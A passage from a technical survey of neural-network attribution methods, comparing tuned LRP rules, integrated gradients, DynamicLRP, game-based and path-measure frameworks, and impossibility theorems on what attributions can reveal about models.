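An unrestricted search would favor relevance maps that score well on its quality measure, even if they explain nothing. For example, a map with all its relevance on one arbitrary pixel is perfectly sparse, and a map that is the same for every image is perfectly robust. LRP's rules exclude most such maps, but a uniform flat rule, which ignores the image, would still score very well on a robustness test that disregards overall scale.

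Perturbation tests are harder to cheat, but they can still be cheated. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes a test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in which integrated gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the score then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, in which small changes mislead a network without removing the object. LRP did not show this problem, but the test used one chosen setting, and a search through thousands of settings may find some that produce the same effect.

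Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) point out that researchers often base measures for heatmaps on intuition, as they do the explanation methods themselves, and that these measures may be unreliable. They propose checking the measures with methods psychologists use to judge whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. For tuned rules, a simpler precaution would be to test the best rule found on new images and with a measure not used in the search. The heatmap test by Hatefi and colleagues used such a measure, and their tuned rules failed it.

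### Whether tuned settings transfer

The best evidence for transfer comes from pruning. Using LRP-ε in every layer gave an average score of 0.656 on the four convolutional networks, almost the same as the average for the four separately tuned settings, three of which were identical to it. On the vision transformer, the same rule matched the tuned settings for attention heads. For linear layers, it scored somewhat lower than the tuned settings but beat every other method in the comparison.

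For heatmaps, the evidence suggests that the best rules for one architecture don't transfer to another. The composite with α = 2 ranked at the top on VGG-16 but at the bottom on EfficientNet-B0, and *AttnLRP* advises tuning γ separately for each vision transformer. Even two networks with the same architecture can differ. Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 models, and only one had learned to ignore uniform patches and still recognized heavily covered images. A perturbation test with such patches would give the two models different scores, and perhaps a different best setting.

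None of these searches varied the network and the data separately on a large scale. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, built a platform that compares eight attribution methods on six architectures and four datasets. Using the same design to compare LRP settings would show how well each setting transfers to other networks and data.

Some parameters can adapt without a search. Gibaru and Nyiri tried a version of LRP-αβ that sets α to a neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, so the balance between positive and negative contributions varies by neuron. This version scored 0.249 on a perturbation test that uses both orders of removal, compared with 0.216 for z+. They compared a few formulas but did not search for the best one, so a tuned fixed setting might have done as well.

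*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (November 2026) explains three models trained on gene activity in individual cells. Two are language models adapted to such data, built on Gemma 2 and Pythia, and the third is scGPT. The researchers selected the most faithful combination of rules for each model. They tested faithfulness by masking genes in an order computed from independent sets of cells, to avoid choosing a combination that scored well only by chance. The selected combinations include LRP-ε for both language models but not for scGPT, although all three models work with the same kind of biological data.

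## Proposals for a single rule or a single principle

The searches produced different settings for different networks, and the tests used to pick those settings were open to doubt. A method with nothing to tune would avoid both problems. People could compare explanations across networks and apply the method to a new architecture without a new derivation. They also couldn't try one rule after another until a heatmap looked right. Several proposals aim for such a method, but they range from fixing a complete formula to fixing little more than a definition of relevance.

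### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, goes furthest, because its formula does not mention layers at all. It compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that should contain no evidence:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt.$$

The integral averages the derivative with respect to feature $i$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The factor in front is the difference between the feature's values at the input and at the baseline. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same attributions, and gates, softmax layers and batch normalization need no separate rules.

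The attributions also add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that each guarantee completeness. Either $f$ has a continuous derivative everywhere, or $f$ has a bounded slope on an open set of inputs and is differentiable at almost every point of each such line. They note that the weaker condition in the original paper is insufficient. A ReLU network can violate the second condition only if part of a line runs exactly along a kink.

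The formula leaves the baseline open. The earlier neuron with weights 2 and 1 and inputs 0 and 1, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, shows how much depends on it:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Input 1 (value 0) | Input 2 (value 1) | LRP rule with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium grey (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | LRP-0 |
| Black (−1, −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Box |
| Nearest root (−0.4, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | w² |
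| White (1, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0 | None |

These matches arise because, if a single ReLU neuron is inactive at the baseline, integrated gradients divides its output exactly as deep Taylor decomposition does when it searches for a root in the direction of that baseline. Choosing between LRP-0, the box rule and the w² rule therefore amounts to choosing between a grey baseline, a black baseline and one that depends on the weights.

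In a deep network the two methods differ because integrated gradients uses one baseline for the whole network, while LRP in effect uses a new one at every neuron. Integrated gradients is simpler to set up because the user makes one choice instead of dozens. That choice depends on the data rather than the architecture, so someone who knows what a blank input looks like can make it without knowing anything about the network.

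But what counts as blank differs between kinds of data. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, a blurred image, a paraphrase of a sentence and a neutral protein sequence as possible baselines. The straight line is also a choice, and other versions follow a path through increasingly blurred images or one defined by a generative model. On CLEVR-XAI, switching from a black baseline to the average colour mattered more than most choices between LRP rules. Bilodeau and colleagues compared a baseline of zeros with one of minimum feature values on eight datasets and found zeros generally worse. They add that knowing the right baseline in advance requires strong knowledge of the data and the model.

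Integrated gradients also did worse than specialized methods on large networks in the earlier tests on Mamba and Llama 2. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They measured the model's probability for the correct answer after blanking out all but the most important tokens, then subtracted its probability after blanking out only those tokens. Higher values are better.

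| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a text | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Averaging the gradient helped on every task, but averaging the attention weights did better. Integrated gradients therefore has a universal formula, but it is not the best method everywhere.

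### One rule for each elementary operation

LRP software usually attaches a rule to a module, such as a linear layer or a whole attention block, so each new kind of module needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* introduces DynamicLRP, which instead attaches rules to individual operations such as matrix multiplications, additions and square roots. New modules mostly recombine these operations.

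DynamicLRP uses the computation graph, the record of operations that a framework such as PyTorch keeps to calculate gradients. It visits the nodes of this graph from the output to the input and applies the rule for each operation. It passes relevance through activation functions unchanged and reuses the gradient code for operations that only rearrange numbers.

The graph stores only the values that differentiation needs. The derivative of $c = a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so the node for an addition does not keep $a$ and $b$, and LRP cannot divide the relevance of $c$ without them. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph, recording each operation it passes, until it reaches a node that stores a value. It runs the recorded operations forwards from that value to recompute $a$ and $b$, then divides the relevance and sends the shares down the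 same route. Skip connections can make two promises wait for each other, and DynamicLRP resolves this by letting a promise search ahead of the normal order. The whole procedure has the same order of running time as an ordinary backward pass.

The software has rules for 47 operations. The researchers checked these against the graphs of 15 models, including image classifiers, language models, speech recognizers and Mamba, and report that the rules cover 31,440 of 31,465 nodes, or 99.92 percent. Their counts for the individual models add up to 600 fewer nodes, but the percentage is the same. Of the 25 uncovered nodes, 24 belong to a variant of the split operation in Mamba and one to weight normalization in a speech model. No model contained more than 26 types of operation.

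This is strong evidence that one piece of software can run LRP on almost any current network. But a node counts as covered if any rule exists for it, so coverage does not show that the resulting explanations are faithful. The researchers tested faithfulness on four of the 15 models, and Mamba was not among them. Mamba's output gate is a plain multiplication, which any operation-level program can cover, yet MambaLRP's scores depended heavily on how relevance was divided at that gate.

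For the two image models, the measure was again the area between the two removal curves. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit 1.69. DynamicLRP's lead came entirely from identifying irrelevant pixels, since Zennit was slightly better at finding the pixels whose removal hurt most. On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, against 0.10 for integrated gradients. According to the paper's text, the transformer was tested on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but the captions of its results tables list the datasets the other way round. The comparisons within each network still stand, but comparing either score with results from other papers would be risky.

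The settings still depended on the model. For the vision transformer, the researchers skipped the softmax and set γ to 130 in the convolution and 0.001 in the linear layers. A γ of 130 makes the rule practically the same as z+. *AttnLRP* had recommended 0.25 and 0.05 for the same architecture. For the two language models, the researchers set γ to 0.001 in the linear layers, and they used AttnLRP's attention rules for Flan-T5 but not for RoBERTa. DynamicLRP therefore provides a universal way to apply rules, but someone still has to choose the rules' parameters.

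Smaller units do not remove the dependence on implementation either. For additions, the paper suggests the ratio-based split that Otsuki and colleagues used for skip connections. If subtraction follows the same rule and both inputs are 1, the earlier two-layer network that computes $x_1$ as $(x_1 + x_2) - x_2$ gives two thirds of the relevance to the irrelevant input $x_2$, one third directly and one third through the sum. A standard rule for addition makes results reproducible, but the rule still needs its own justification.

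Layer-wise target propagation makes a similar claim of universality for transformers. It starts with the vector that represents the predicted token at the output and carries it backward through the frozen network. Jantsch and colleagues state that the method works for any transformer variant. At each gated feed-forward layer, however, it mixes two routes with weights that add up to 1, one through the gate and one through the signal. At each attention head it mixes three, through the query, the key and the value:

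$$\mu_{\text{gate}} + \mu_{\text{signal}} = 1, \qquad \mu_Q + \mu_K + \mu_V = 1.$$

The earlier product rules are special cases of these weights. Setting $\mu_V = 1$ holds attention fixed, as CP-LRP does, while ½ for the value and ¼ each for the query and key corresponds to the equal splits of AttnLRP. The two methods can therefore be compared as different choices of weights, and the tests on BERT and GPT-2 give little reason to expect that the same weights will suit every model.

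### Propagation as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) seeks a more abstract unifying principle by describing the backward pass as a game in which two players move a token through the network from output to input. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop or continue. The turn passes to the opponent when the token crosses a connection with a negative weight. An input's attribution is the weighted frequency with which the token reaches it on the first player's turn, minus the frequency with which it does so on the opponent's turn.

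Two familiar methods can be derived from this game, as in the example of a ReLU neuron with inputs of 1 and weights of 3, −3 and 1. In the first version, the Stopping Game, the token moves to an input with a probability proportional to the size of its weight, here 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and the result is multiplied by 7, the sum of those sizes. The negative weight on the second connection changes whose turn it is, which makes that input's share negative. The inputs therefore receive 3, −3 and 1, which is the gradient.

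In the second version, the Routing Game, the token enters either a positive or a negative stream. In the positive stream it goes to input 1 with probability 0.75 and input 3 with probability 0.25, and in the negative stream it always goes to input 2. Weighting the streams by α = 2 and β = 1 gives inputs 1, 2 and 3 shares of 1.5, −1 and 0.5, the same as LRP-αβ. The paper proves both equivalences for whole ReLU networks. The Routing Game also provides a theoretical account of LRP-αβ beyond the z+ case, which the original work on deep Taylor decomposition had left as an open problem.

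The Routing Game also adds parameters. A temperature τ controls how strongly the token's moves are weighted toward large contributions, by making shares proportional to contributions raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1 the positive stream divides 0.75 to 0.25, as in LRP-αβ, while at τ = 0.5 it divides 0.9 to 0.1. Other parameters steer the players away from neurons whose values change strongly with noise, or average the result over shifted copies of the image.

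The researchers chose settings for these and all competing methods by trying 2,021 configurations on 50 images. They then tested the selected configurations on 565 other images. The results below are for ViT-B-16. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

| Method | Share of relevance inside the object | Score while removing the top 20 percent | Largest change under small perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
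| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.46 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.30 |
| Routing Game, exact LRP-αβ | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.17 |
| Routing Game, tuned for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.73 |

The tuned game scored highest on localization but was less faithful and much less robust than the exact version. Even a setting tuned for faithfulness scored only 6.78 in the removal test, below AttnLRP. Among the established rules, LRP-ε did best in this test on VGG-16, LRP-γ on ResNet-50 and AttnLRP on the transformer.

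One result favours fixed settings. The researchers took the parameters they had tuned on ImageNet photographs and used them unchanged on Pascal VOC, while retuning every competing method. The game still scored highest on localization, with 0.459 against 0.413 for the best competitor, though other methods again scored higher on faithfulness. The network was the same and both collections consist of photographs, so the result shows only that the settings transfer between fairly similar cases.

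A rule keeps its flaws when it is recast as a game. After the researchers replaced all the transformer's weights with random ones, the maps from the exact LRP-αβ setting still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals, the highest of any method they tested. The researchers acknowledge that the architecture alone does not determine which game to use, and that their exact results hold only for ReLU networks and for attention with its weights and normalization held fixed.

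### Relevance as a measure over paths

The other recent framework starts with a definition. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, consider every path that picks one neuron from each layer, and give each path a positive or negative amount of relevance. They require that the amounts for separate sets of paths add up and that all paths together have a total of 1. The relevance of a neuron is then the sum over all paths through it:

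$$R(n_l) = \sum_{\text{paths through } n_l} R(n_0, n_1, \dots, n_L).$$

Relevance works like probability, except that its values can be negative. One can define the joint relevance of two neurons in different layers, or the fraction of the relevance passing through one neuron that also passes through another. Relevance values from different layers are comparable because the total is always 1. Xiong and colleagues use this approach to find groups of channels in VGG-16 that work together on features of the target class and that an analysis of one layer at a time could miss.

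The framework applies to any architecture after a formal conversion. A recurrent network becomes a chain with one layer per step, and an input that enters at an intermediate layer is copied into the layers below. Xiong and colleagues state that, under mild conditions, existing LRP algorithms fit the definition apart from a constant factor.

Many rules fit the definition because it requires little. For the neuron with weights 3, −3 and 1, the shares from LRP-0 and those from z+ both add up to 1, so both are valid relevance measures. At a gate, the definition allows both an equal split and giving all the relevance to the signal. Normalization is another form of conservation, which was already too weak to select a rule. The framework makes clear what quantity a rule computes only after someone has chosen the rule.

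### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

The proposals so far still require some choice, and two theoretical results suggest that this is unavoidable. For the first, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight attribution methods, including gradient × input, integrated gradients and LIME, all fit a simple model $g$ to the network $f$ around the input. The methods differ in the region where they fit $g$ and in how they measure the error.

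Their theorem needs a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple models, usually linear ones, and an error measure $\ell$ that is zero across a region only if $f$ and $g$ agree there. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the class can achieve over all inputs:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x).$$

However accurate an explanation $g^*$ is in its own region, there is another region containing a point where its error is at least $d$. Han and colleagues prove this by finding the input where $g^*$ is most wrong and taking the line from the original input to that point as the new region. The error at that point is at least $d$ because $d$ is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve.

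A single ReLU with inputs from −1 to 1 shows how modest the claim is. The line $g(x) = x$ matches it exactly for positive inputs but is off by 1 at −1. The best line through the origin, $g(x) = x/2$, is off by at most 0.5, so $d = 0.5$. If the network is itself linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem does not rule anything out.

Han and colleagues tested seven of the methods on a small network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. When they set features to zero, integrated gradients, gradient × input and three removal-based methods were best at identifying unimportant features. When they added small random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, were best. Which methods did best thus depended largely on the perturbation used in the test. This fits the earlier finding that the preferred LRP settings change with the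 quality measure.

Han and colleagues exclude LRP from their framework because it can give different results for networks that compute the same function, but this exclusion is too broad. Using LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network is equivalent to gradient × input if the denominators include the biases. Gradient × input is one of the eight methods in the framework, so the theorem covers that case. The theorem does not cover z+, LRP-γ or composites in general, which need not approximate the function in any region.

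### Equal attributions for models that behave differently

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a stronger result about a more specific question, whether a user can tell from the attributions alone how the output reacts when feature $j$ moves slightly, by at most δ, while the other features stay fixed. The user has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete means here that the attributions add up to the output minus its average over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

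$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature receives the attribution it would have under its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties under the conditions given earlier, and so does SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

A further assumption is that feature $j$ can take values outside the small interval in question, and that the baseline gives those values some probability. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that follow either behaviour inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

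Under these conditions, let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user recognizes it, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. Then any way of deciding from the attributions alone satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss, with ½ for each, already reaches this limit. In the worst case, the attributions are therefore no better than guessing.

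A model with one feature shows how the proof works. If the feature's value is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness forces the attribution to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose one model rises around 1 and another falls around 1, but outside that neighbourhood both curve so that each outputs 1 at both 0 and 1. Both attributions are then zero, so they cannot be used to distinguish the models. This happens because the attribution depends on the distant baseline, whose influence stays the same however small the neighbourhood becomes. The plain gradient uses no baseline and differs between the two models.

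The theorem covers the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, which makes the task harder than if the features were whole objects.

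The theorem limits what a user can infer from the results of methods that meet its two requirements, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Sarpong and Commey instead summarize it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Most LRP rules do not meet the theorem's premises. The theorem treats an attribution as a property of the function, whereas z+ and LRP-γ also depend on how the network computes it. LRP-0 on a ReLU network depends only on the function, but it is not complete if the network has biases. In the earlier example of two equivalent networks with biases, it gave the inputs relevances of 3 and −1, which add up to 2, although the output was only 1 higher than for an input of zeros. Without biases, LRP-0 equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and is complete, but the class of models is then too limited for the theorem,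 because the output of such a network always grows in proportion to its input and cannot bend in the way the proof requires.

A rule that falls outside the theorem can still be uninformative. Suppose one neuron has weights 3, −3 and 1, and another has weights 0.75, 0 and 0.25. When all inputs are 1, both neurons output 1, and z+ assigns the inputs of each the shares 0.75, 0 and 0.25. But a small increase in the second input lowers the first neuron's output and doesn't change the second neuron's. A z+ value of zero can therefore mean either that an input has no effect or that it works against the prediction.

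The two theorems show that an attribution can be used to answer some questions about a model but not others, so the choice of method should depend on the question. Neither theorem favours composites over a single rule. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer the questions in their own experiments. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether any of ten features influences a model whose slope is at most 1, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms.

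That calculation requires a known limit on the slope. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the same point about explanations in general. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one input is uninformative about the function as a whole, and common explanations become informative only under assumptions about the model's robustness or simplicity. The same heatmap can therefore justify firm conclusions about one network and almost none about another, depending on how smoothly each behaves around the image.
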